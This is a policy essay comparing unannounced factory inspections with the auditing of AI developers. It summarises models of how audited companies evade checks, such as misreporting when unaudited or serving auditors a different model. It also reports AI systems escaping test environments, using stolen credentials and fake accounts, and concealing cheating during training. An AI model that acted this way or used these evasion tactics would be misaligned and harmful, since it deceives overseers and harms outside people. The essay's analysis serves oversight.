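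The FDA has twice tried short notice abroad. From January 2014 to August 2015, it gave factories in India one business day's notice or less. In a book excerpt quoted by Chemjobber (2019), the journalist Katherine Eban calls the results "instantaneous". Eban describes two investigators who went to a plant in northern India on a Sunday because they feared it had heard about their planned Monday visit. The story suggests how easily a surprise can leak, but it can't show how many more violations the policy uncovered. The FDA ended the initiative partly because it had not set proper criteria for judging it.

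The second attempt, a pilot in India and China, began in March 2022 and has a much better plan. In a 2024 follow-up, GAO reports that the FDA intends to compare about 250 unannounced inspections with about 250 announced at least eight weeks ahead. By May 2024, the FDA had started 94 unannounced and 20 announced inspections in India, and 16 unannounced and 12 announced in China. According to *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* (Sweeney, 2025), the pilot was about 61% complete in October 2025 and the FDA was still evaluating it. The FDA had nevertheless announced in May 2025 that it would make more unannounced inspections abroad.

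Even when complete, the results may understate the value of surprise, because the pilot counts an inspection as unannounced if the factory has up to 72 hours' notice. A factory can't rebuild a laboratory in three days, but it can coach staff or tidy up records.

Research on hospitals has mostly covered the inspection itself. Gandhi and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Barnett, Olenski and Jena of patient mortality during unannounced accreditation visits to US hospitals. They group it with work on window-dressing, which means behaving better during or immediately around an inspection. Comparing inspection weeks with the weeks around them can reveal a sudden improvement, but it would miss the slow cycle in nursing homes, where effort is already rising months before the inspectors arrive.

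### Unannounced inspections that suppliers can predict

A buyer can keep every audit date secret and still create the same cycle as in the nursing homes. If it audits a high-risk factory about once a year, as Sedex recommends, the factory can relax for several months after each audit and is likely to be near its best when the next auditor arrives. In the nursing home model, the average violation is 19% less likely at the effort level typical of the end of a cycle than at the starting level. This cycle may help explain why Short and colleagues found so little difference between announced and unannounced audits.

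Keeping the inspection date secret prevents last-minute preparation, and making the timing unpredictable also discourages the supplier from neglecting safety for months at a time. Neither measure does much against a supplier that permanently keeps a second, falsified set of records.

Audits can be randomly timed and still give auditors the same number of visits each week. A buyer with 300 suppliers could draw six names at random every week from the full list, including suppliers it has just audited. Each supplier would then have a 2% chance of being audited in any given week, and would be audited once every 50 weeks on average.

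### What surprise costs

In a summary from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Maggie Shi, who co-wrote the nursing home study, describes less predictable timing as "essentially budget-neutral". This is plausible for nursing homes, where inspectors already come without notice. By interpolation between the study's simulated schedules, a regulator that switched to unpredictable timing could save 886 lives with about 9% fewer inspections. But if the switch raised the cost of each inspection by more than about 10%, the regulator would do better to keep its current timing.

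Surprise inspections abroad can take far more resources than that. For safety, the FDA decided to send two investigators on each unannounced inspection in the pilot, whereas most of its foreign inspections had used one. With a fixed number of investigators, this could halve the number of visits. The agency is also short of investigators. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) reports that vacancies among the FDA's drug investigators rose from 9% to 16% between November 2021 and June 2024, partly because of the travel. In China, new visa procedures and espionage laws slowed the pilot further. FDAnews' *FDA Begins Unannounced Inspections in India* (2022) describes two more obstacles, economic zones where inspectors need an escort and unreliable transport in remote areas.

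An investigator who arrives unexpectedly may also be unable to inspect the factory. In the first phase in India, one factory had gone out of business, and another, whose products the FDA could already stop at the border, said it was not ready. The FDA sent the investigators to other factories the next day. GAO reports no outright refusals in that phase. The FDA can take action against a factory that delays or refuses an inspection, which gives factories a reason not to refuse. A buyer could do the same by stating in its contracts that a refusal counts as a failed audit.

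A more common objection to unannounced audits is that staff and records may be unavailable. Sweeney gives this as the FDA's main reason for announcing certain inspections, and Sedex's suppliers made the same argument for keeping announced audits. A buyer could split the audit in two. The auditor would arrive without notice to tour the site, interview workers and copy the time sheets and payroll files kept there, then set a date to see anything held elsewhere. The supplier would have time to falsify the later documents, but would have to make them match the copies the auditor already had.

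Surprise inspections can also reduce cooperation, and this harm is the hardest to measure. Under a statement of intent signed in February 2014, Indian officials were to accompany FDA investigators on inspections. FDAnews' *India Not Getting Advance Notice of Inspections, Officials Charge* reports that they later accused the FDA of inspecting factories without them. The FDA denied this and said it was still working out how to include them. Each additional person who knows the date can leak it, but a foreign inspector may need the local authorities' help to get in. A buyer can similarly lose the cooperation of suppliers that see a surprise visit as an accusation. It can make the visits less insulting by telling all its suppliers in advance that it chooses them by lot, which reveals nothing about the date.

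## Formal models of auditing AI developers

In the newest inspection models, the audited party is an AI company. It has two advantages over a factory. It produces most of the figures an auditor reads, and its software can give auditors different answers from the ones it gives customers. All the results below come from mathematics or simulation, not from records of real audits of AI developers.

### Reports that nobody checks

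*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports on its own system twice a year for six years (12 rounds). Each report gives a rate, such as the share of harmful requests the system refuses, and the number of cases used to calculate it. The auditor commits to a policy first, and the company then commits to a way of reporting.

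The company can delay bad news by two rounds, overstate the rate by five percentage points, or measure the rate in five ways and publish the best result. It can also shrink its sample from 1,000 cases to 100 while overstating the rate by five points, or overstate it by that much only in rounds the auditor will skip.

In an audited round, the auditor learns the true rate and flags the report if the reported rate differs from it by more than chance would explain. The tolerance is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the reported rate and n is the number of cases. For a reported rate of 0.5, the tolerance is 0.031 with 1,000 cases and 0.098 with 100. The auditor would therefore flag an exaggeration of 0.05 with 1,000 cases but not with 100.

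The table shows when the auditor first flags the company under three policies, if the company knows the audit dates.

| What the company does | Audit every third round | The same, with at least 500 cases required | Two audits, then every round after a suspicious gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds five points in every round | Round 3 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
| Adds five points and shrinks the sample | Never | Round 3 | Never |
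| Adds five points only in unaudited rounds | Never | Never | Never |

The minimum sample works against the second tactic because the auditor flags any report based on fewer than 500 cases. This rule would also flag an honest company that had only 300 users to report on. At 500 cases the tolerance is still 0.044, so a company could add four percentage points in every round without failing an audit.

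The third policy, escalation, limits the damage from open exaggeration. With audits every third round, the company misreports 50 cases in each of eight unaudited rounds, or 400 in all. Escalation cuts this to 200, because the first suspicious gap triggers an audit in every later round. It fails against the shrunken sample because the extra audits apply the same wide tolerance.

Neither remedy works against a company that is honest whenever the auditor looks. The auditor sees full samples and no gaps, so escalation never begins. The company can then misreport in ten rounds instead of eight, for a total of 500 cases. The policy that did best against a careless company therefore does worse than a fixed schedule when the company is well-informed.

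Exaggerating is riskier for the company if the auditor keeps the dates private. Suppose the auditor announces that it will draw four of the 12 rounds by lot but doesn't reveal which. A company that exaggerates in one round has a one in three chance of being audited in that round. If it exaggerates in three rounds, the chance that at least one is audited is 75%, and with eight rounds it is 99.8%. Burnat and Davidson's own test confirms that the company can no longer show a zero gap in every audit. A private schedule doesn't solve the problem of small samples, so the auditor would also need to set a minimum sample size.

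The weakest assumption is that an auditor who checks learns the true rate. For many properties of an AI system, such as how often it would help with a serious crime, nobody has a true figure to compare with the report. Burnat and Davidson also don't specify payoffs, so their simulation can't predict which tactic a company would choose. To predict that, researchers would need to know what companies gain from exaggerating and how their reports differ between audited and unaudited periods.

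Honest companies also get flagged by chance in about 5% of audits, so an honest company has about a 19% chance of being flagged at least once in four audits. If the auditor widens its tolerance to keep that four-audit chance at 5%, it takes longer to catch a company that publishes the best of five measurements. With audits every third round, the average delay rises from 2.7 rounds to 4.2.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proves that, under its assumptions, an auditor gains nothing by responding to what agents report. The paper has in mind a large population of benefit claimants, none of whom can shift the overall pattern of reports. The result may not apply to frontier AI developers, because there are so few that a single company could shift that pattern.

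*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simpler calculation for a company with 20 controls on its use of data. An auditor checks eight of them a year and spots a deficiency in a checked control 80% of the time. The chance of finding a given deficiency is therefore 0.8 × 8/20, or 32% in one year and 69% over three. The book concludes that better detection matters more than more auditors, but its example suggests otherwise. Perfect detection would raise the yearly chance only to 40%, whereas checking all 20 controls would raise it to 80%. The three-year figure also assumes that the audits are independent. If the auditor misses the same well-hidden fifth of deficiencies every time, the chance over three years falls to 63%, and it can never exceed 80% however many audits there are.

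### Checking that a model has forgotten

Privacy laws in the European Union and China let people ask a company to delete their data. Deleting the files isn't enough if the company has already trained an AI model on them, because the data still influence the model. Machine unlearning is a set of methods for removing that influence without retraining the model from scratch. It usually makes the model less accurate, so companies have a reason to do it badly.

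Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, model the enforcement of data deletion as an inspection game. The company chooses how much influence, ε, the deleted data keeps in the model, where zero means complete removal. The model loses accuracy in proportion to η²/ε, where η is the share of the training data the company must delete. At the same time, the auditor chooses a number of tests, m, at a cost of 1 each. The probability that at least one test fails is 1 − e^(−mε), and a single failure brings a fine and an order to reduce ε to a legal standard or below. The auditor's payoff rises with fines and falls with the cost of testing and with ε.

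There is exactly one equilibrium. The table shows it for a fine of 20 and a legal standard of 0.1, with accuracy losses based on the paper's experiment.

| Share of data to delete | Influence left (ε) | Number of tests | Chance of a fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.060 | 3.0 | 16% |
| 2% | 0.084 | 6.2 | 40% |
| 4.6% | 0.136 | 7.4 | 63% |
| 10% | 0.167 | 7.2 | 70% |
| 20% | 0.175 | 7.2 | 71% |

Lin and colleagues emphasise that the auditor eventually tests less as deletion requests increase. When more data must go, thorough removal reduces accuracy more, so the company leaves more of the data's influence behind. Each test is then more likely to detect that influence, so the auditor needs fewer tests. The logic is sound, but the effect here is small. The number of tests falls about 3% from its peak, and even with a fine of 30 it would never fall by more than 12%. Lin and colleagues note that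 China, where fines are steep and many requests are expected, adopted rules in 2025 that require less frequent audits, but an effect this small is a poor explanation for those rules.

Their second surprising result is that the auditor always does better by announcing the number of tests in advance. Commitment also helps the auditor in the basic inspection game, but there it stops the violations. If 2% of the data must be removed and the auditor gives equal weight to its two aims, announcing lets it cut the number of tests from 6.2 to 2.7 and raises its payoff by 45%. But the data's remaining influence on the model rises from 0.084 to 0.118, so a company that had met the legal standard now breaks it.

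The auditor accepts this because it counts fines as income, and a company that deletes thoroughly pays fewer of them. An auditor that cared enough about compliance would announce more tests instead. The result therefore supports keeping fines out of the auditor's budget as much as it supports openness. It concerns only the number of tests, so it doesn't support announcing inspection dates.

The rule that one failed test proves a violation is a serious weakness. If the auditor ran six tests, a company that exactly met the standard would have about a 45% chance of being fined. Lin and colleagues also assume that the tests are independent, although they accept that tests on the same model may share errors. They further assume that the auditor knows how much accuracy the company loses by deleting data. They estimated that loss using a program with 7,850 parameters that recognises handwritten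 digits. Nobody seems to have measured it for a large commercial model, so regulators can't rely on the numbers yet.

### Paying auditors to look

Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Both eyes open*, ask how a government should pay private auditors if it can't tell good ones from bad ones. Their model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. A good auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time but loses 1 unit of payoff because its tools and staff are expensive. A bad auditor catches no unsafe companies and breaks even. The companies race to release a new technology, and skipping safety work makes a company faster but may cause a disaster.

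In the model by Bova and colleagues, a company is always safe, always unsafe, or safe only when it faces a good auditor. The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy others who earn more rather than calculate the best choice. Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to spend 1.2 per company. Under an "adversarial" incentive, the government pays the auditor for each unsafe company it catches. Under a "vigilant" incentive, the government pays every auditor but takes the money back if the auditor passed a company that turns out to be unsafe.

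Suppose that companies are safe only when they face a good auditor. Under the adversarial incentive, a good auditor has nobody to catch and loses the 1 it invested, while a bad one loses nothing. So auditors stop investing, and companies stop being safe. A larger bounty doesn't help, because nobody earns it. Under the vigilant incentive, a good auditor keeps its payment of 1.2 and earns 0.2 after subtracting its investment. A bad auditor has to return the payment and earns 0, so auditors do better by investing.

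If companies are unsafe whoever audits them, however, a smaller reward can make good auditing profitable when it is offered as a bounty. The bounty must exceed 1.7, whereas the vigilant payment must exceed 2.8, because even a good auditor often misses something and loses the money. A vigilant payment that high would also keep good auditors at work where the risks are low, which Bova and colleagues call overregulation. A government facing widespread violations might therefore start with bounties, although mixing the two incentives made the vigilant payment less effective in their simulations.

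The vigilant incentive depends on the government discovering what bad auditors missed, and the model assumes that it always does. If it discovers only a share v of these cases, a bad auditor keeps 1.2 × (1 − v) on average, and investing is more profitable only if v is above 83%. If the government finds half the cases, it must pay more than 2 per company to make investing more profitable. In Gujarat, engineers could repeat a pollution reading within weeks, so an auditor who invented results risked losing a bonus. A dangerous ability that an auditor missed in an AI model might go undiscovered for years, and nobody knows what share of such failures governments would find.

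Bova and colleagues also assume that companies see how good an auditor is before deciding how safe to be. This is plausible for a company that chooses its auditor, but less so for one whose auditor the government assigns. When the researchers cut the number of companies in the model from 50 to 10, paying auditors helped less, which is a concern because there are so few frontier AI developers.

### Doing the minimum

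An AI company may also comply with every visible requirement while doing little to prevent harm. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a vendor that sells an AI system to another business. The vendor chooses how auditable to be and how much care to take. The customer then decides how closely to monitor the system, and a regulator penalises harm only if someone produces evidence of it.

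The customer requires a minimum level of openness before it buys. The vendor provides only that minimum, because more openness costs money and makes a penalty more likely. A customer that can't easily switch vendors also monitors less, since it can do little with what it finds. In the paper's example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor takes no care. Without independent audits, it is 37% if switching is hard and 27% if switching is easy. Adding strong independent audits reduces it to zero.

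Under the paper's formula, audits less than half as strong as those in its example would be enough, however hard it is to switch. But the model assumes the vendor cannot deceive the auditors, so it leaves out the extra hiding that tougher audits can provoke. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that ceremonial or captured audits would add little. Their figures are illustrative. Replacing them would require measuring how much independent access raises a vendor's risk of a penalty.

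Other models of AI regulation leave out evasion. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) assumes perfect enforcement. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds that weak safety rules can reduce safety if they apply only to companies that adapt a general-purpose model. It assumes strict penalties for any breach, so this effect comes from which companies the rules cover, not from hiding. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) lets the regulator choose whether to act, and finds that it tends towards inaction as oversight becomes more expensive. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists audits of voluntary safety promises among the questions its simulation could address, but does not simulate them.

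*Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) models the closest counterpart to a supplier's efforts to hide violations, but it models AI training, where the penalties fall on the AI system and not on its developer. The system can work honestly, cheat openly, conceal its cheating or report that it can't do a task. Once training penalises the cheating it detects, honest work wins on tasks the system can solve, but concealed cheating wins on those it can't. A large enough reward for correct reports removes the concealed cheating. Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about suppliers' self-reports. The simulated system knows which tasks it can solve, but a real one may not.

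### Showing the auditor a different model

Volkswagen had to build test detection into every car, but an AI company that recognises an auditor's account or questions can send those requests to a safer model. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches itself and deleted the scam advertisements it found. The regulators therefore saw fewer of them than a full search would have shown.

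Godinot and colleagues study a company that must show that its system approves two groups of people at similar rates. The company wants to pass without improving the system, so it changes some of the answers it gives the auditor. If the auditor asks about 200 people from each group, changing two of the 400 answers hides a gap of one percentage point. The auditor can plant a few questions whose real answers it already knows, for example from using the public service. If it plants five and the company has a 20% chance of recognising each one, the auditor catches the two changes only 2% of the time.

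The proposed remedy is to make the company commit to answers to 2,000 questions. The auditor then reads 400 of the answers, using a cryptographic method that hides which ones. By the paper's formula, a company can be 95% sure of passing by falsifying 220 answers, and five planted questions would then expose it 37% of the time. In tests on three datasets, hiding the audit questions often roughly doubled the chance of detection.

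The protection is weaker against a company willing to risk failing the audit. To pass about half the time, it needs to change only ten of the 2,000 answers, and the auditor's chance of catching it falls back to 2%. The method therefore works best when failing an audit has very serious consequences. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) instead proposes that the auditor compare the answers with private expectations of how an honest system would answer. This works only if the company can't guess those expectations.

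A related group of papers examines whether a company serves its customers the model it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes providers that secretly substitute a cheaper model. To avoid detection, such a provider can answer well-known test questions with the real model or mix the two models at random. To counter such evasion, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes audit questions that look like ordinary requests, so the audit works like an unannounced inspection.

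Large changes to a model are easy to detect. In *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026), an auditor who saw only the answers of a secretly altered model, Qwen3-8B, needed 1.08 answers on average to detect the change. Occasional substitution is much harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026) models a provider that answers a random share of requests with a substitute model. If that share is 5%, an auditor who asks 20 questions has a 36% chance of never reaching the substitute, and needs 90 questions to reduce that chance to 1%. The auditor must still spot a few odd answers among many genuine ones. Honest providers also run the same model in slightly different ways, so a sensitive test may wrongly flag them. The paper requires a test to flag any honest provider at most 10% of the time.

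For these substitution tests, the auditor needs its own copy of the advertised model for comparison. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Qwen, but most frontier AI developers don't release their models' weights. An outside auditor could instead ask the same questions during the audit and later through ordinary customer accounts, but it would have to allow for legitimate updates in between. No published figures show how often developers give auditors and customers different models, so formal models can describe how substitution would work but not how common it is.

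### Passing with two models that fail

A company might also pass an honest test by combining models that would each fail it. Suppose a rule allows an error rate of at most 15% for men and for women. One model makes errors for 10% of men and 20% of women, and another does the reverse, so both fail. A company that sends each request to one of the two at random has an error rate of 15% for both groups, and passes.

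Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, prove that this problem limits what a regulator can achieve through incentives. In their model, a company pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence under which its earnings depend on its test results. The regulator wants every failing company to lose money and every compliant one to profit. Under any licence, a mixture of two failing models earns the average of what the two would earn separately. If both would lose money, so does the mixture, even when it complies with the rule. The regulator can therefore achieve its aim only if no mixture of failing models complies.

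Checklists often break this condition, because a company can mix models that each fail in a different way. The regulator can tighten the rule so that such mixtures also fail, but it then rejects some companies that met the original standard. Whether mixing counts as evasion depends on the rule's purpose. A mixture can give men and women truly equal error rates without improving either model. A regulator that objected could test each model separately, but it would need to know which models the company runs, and the company's answers alone may not reveal that.

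## Auditing AI developers in practice

In late 2026, most outsiders who inspect frontier AI developers do so by invitation. The companies largely decide what an evaluator may see, and few of their promises are legally binding. But some evaluators now have far more access than a factory auditor gets in a three-day visit.

### Inspection by invitation

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises one of its terms as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering binding rules. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors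 to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the audits will be arranged in the same way as those that produced so many false reports in Gujarat.

Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which depends on the companies' cooperation, also test models. AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious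 code. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on, which it no longer does in such tests. If nine in 43 is the model's true rate, an evaluator who stopped after ten runs would have had about a 10% chance of missing this behaviour entirely.

The best-known private evaluator is METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text those models generate while reasoning. Anthropic went further in October, when it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have desks and equipment at the company. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs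 indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can insist on redacting certain sensitive findings.

Anthropic has also engaged the consulting firm Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with AI developers.

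Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is no real check either, because it has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses the social ties. The objection about authority is the most serious, because an evaluator who can lose access at any time has a reason to be tactful. Companies also revise their promises. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic's current safety policy drops earlier commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defends the change as necessary flexibility, but in the inspection models such flexibility makes a promise less useful.

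### What the law allows inspectors to do

The European Union's AI Act gives officials the strongest powers. Under Article 92, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether it complies, if the developer's documents don't settle the question, or to investigate serious risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an interface, or to its source code. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

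A developer knows about an Article 92 evaluation in advance, because the request for access has to state its purpose and set a deadline. The EU's general product rules, however, allow unannounced visits to a company's premises. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives the AI Office those powers over a system that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. An inspector could therefore arrive without notice to check the chatbot, but would need a written request to examine the model underneath it.

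California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and say how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. An incident is not itself a violation, but failing to report one is, so developers face effectively no penalty for reporting it themselves. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Like California, New York does not require an outside audit. Its RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

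These penalties imply very different inspection rates. Suppose that hiding an incident until after a product launch is worth $20 million to a developer. If the developer risks only a $1 million fine, the basic inspection game implies that California would have to catch it 95% of the time (20/21) to deter it. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum EU fine is $1.5 billion, so a 1.3% chance of getting caught would be enough. California's fine alone is therefore a weak deterrent, though lawsuits and lost customers would add to the losses from getting caught in either place.

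### Levels of assurance

An audit of an AI developer means little to readers unless they know how thorough it was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make this clear.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Audits a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on the company's information | Best current practice, and the recommended baseline |
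| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and assesses the whole company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and covers more systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously and can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Employee-like access could bring an audit up to the second level, if the evaluators use it to examine the whole company. The fourth level is much harder to reach, because the auditor could not rely on the company for any fact that mattered. The auditor would have to confirm that customers get the same model it tested, that the logs are complete and that the company isn't training another model in secret.

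One way to look for a secret model is to compare the computing power a company owns with the work it declares, much as a buyer might compare a factory's machines with its orders. Even small gaps would matter, because training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year, according to figures cited in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, 5% of the computing needed for a leading model today would have been about enough to train a leading model two years ago. An auditor who accounted for 95% of a company's computing therefore could not rule out a second model.

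Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient firm, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies. The best-tested candidate is the Gujarat reform, which paid auditors from a central pool and assigned them at random. It would be hard to copy exactly, because there are few qualified evaluators and a developer may reasonably object to letting randomly assigned outsiders read its most valuable secrets.

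In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, thinks it is too early to talk about auditing. Cotra argues that the companies' claims are too vague to verify and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. The first claim in the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports this point. It says that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", which an auditor cannot check as simply as whether a factory is missing a staircase. Cotra would prefer investigators to gather evidence and publish as much of it as possible, which would also let other scientists recognise an evaluator who is too friendly to a company.

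Her objection is strongest for hidden aims and abilities. Other claims are already specific enough to check, for example that a company ran the tests it promised before a release, or that its test environments are cut off from the internet.

### Auditors on the developer's own staff

A developer can also employ auditors who report directly to its board. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires each company that signs to make its board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance about how the company manages serious risks. Gomez and colleagues compare what such auditors could examine.

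| What they audit | How fast the result goes out of date | Cost | Delay to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour and abilities | Fast | High | High |
| Surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring | Moderately fast | Medium | Medium |
| Decision-making and board oversight | Slowly | Low | Low |
| All three together | Slowly | High | Medium |

Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. At that pace, a company releases about three models between annual audits, so a yearly schedule may fit the board's procedures but be too infrequent to keep up with new models. They also consider quarterly, ad hoc and continuous audits, and note that frequent audits take time from the teams working on safety.

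An AI developer's internal auditors create fewer security risks than visiting auditors, and they can see more. But the supply-chain evidence in favour of in-house auditors doesn't apply to them, because those in-house auditors worked for the buyer, while a developer's work for the company being audited, as a factory's compliance manager does. The internal auditors' reports would be most useful if an outside auditor could read all of them, including earlier drafts.

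### What METR's access revealed

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them. The review process can change the published reports. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of a report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the second.

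In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the same model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument drew on a survey of how people used the model, but METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It agreed only because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

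The October review dealt with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the August report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, as Anthropic claimed, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

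Even this limited access, without tests or interviews, changed their assessment. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

More access would not necessarily settle the main question, because Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Their agreement therefore offers limited reassurance. If there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and the methods would detect a high risk only 30% of the time, a reassuring result lowers that chance to about 7%. If the methods would detect it 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%.

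A review with much more access followed in November. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had the private report and extensive other non-public data. It again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. This finding is more useful than a simple pass because it suggests that the company may have less time to prepare than it thought.

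Anthropic's control over the text also changed. It could have vetoed the October review, though it made no redactions and METR altered only minor points after its feedback. In November, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could say whether it had done so and whether any conclusion depended on the missing text. That right to disclose matters even if a company never abuses its veto, because a veto leaves readers unable to tell a company with nothing to hide from one that blocked critical reviews.

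### Employees as witnesses

Workers revealed much of what went wrong in factories. Employees of AI developers could be equally important, since they know which tests the company ran and which results it left out. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how uncertain their position is.

The dispute began when a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI revealed this in July. It brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes the company as saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

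The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The letter says Balesni, who worked with other companies to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

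OpenAI says that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reports that the company described a "significant breach of trust". OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three researchers shared, so outsiders can't judge who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a sensible rule about confidential files while helping an investigator, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people who embarrass it.

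Whoever is right, the dismissals may make other employees less willing to talk. The three researchers said they feared this had already happened. If staff don't know what they may tell an evaluator, the careful ones will say little, and the evaluator will miss more.

California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the most serious risks if they report a danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company, but it doesn't mention private evaluators. A company that welcomes evaluators could close this gap by writing down what its staff may show them, and by letting the evaluators choose whom to interview in private, as Sedex's rules do for factories.

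### Where the comparison with factories breaks down

AI auditors have far fewer sites to cover than factory auditors. A large retailer may buy from thousands of factories, whereas six companies signed the White House accord. Giving each company a team as large as METR's at Anthropic would take 36 people. Random selection helps inspectors who can't be everywhere, but here they could afford to be present permanently at every company. However, auditors also have very few potential clients. An evaluator that offends one of six developers may lose a large part of its work, so the temptation to write lenient reports is even greater than in the garment industry.

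AI developers can also record nearly everything their models do. These logs preserve the evidence, so the date of an audit matters less, but somebody still has to search the right ones. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff came across that set in August while preparing files for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no others as serious.

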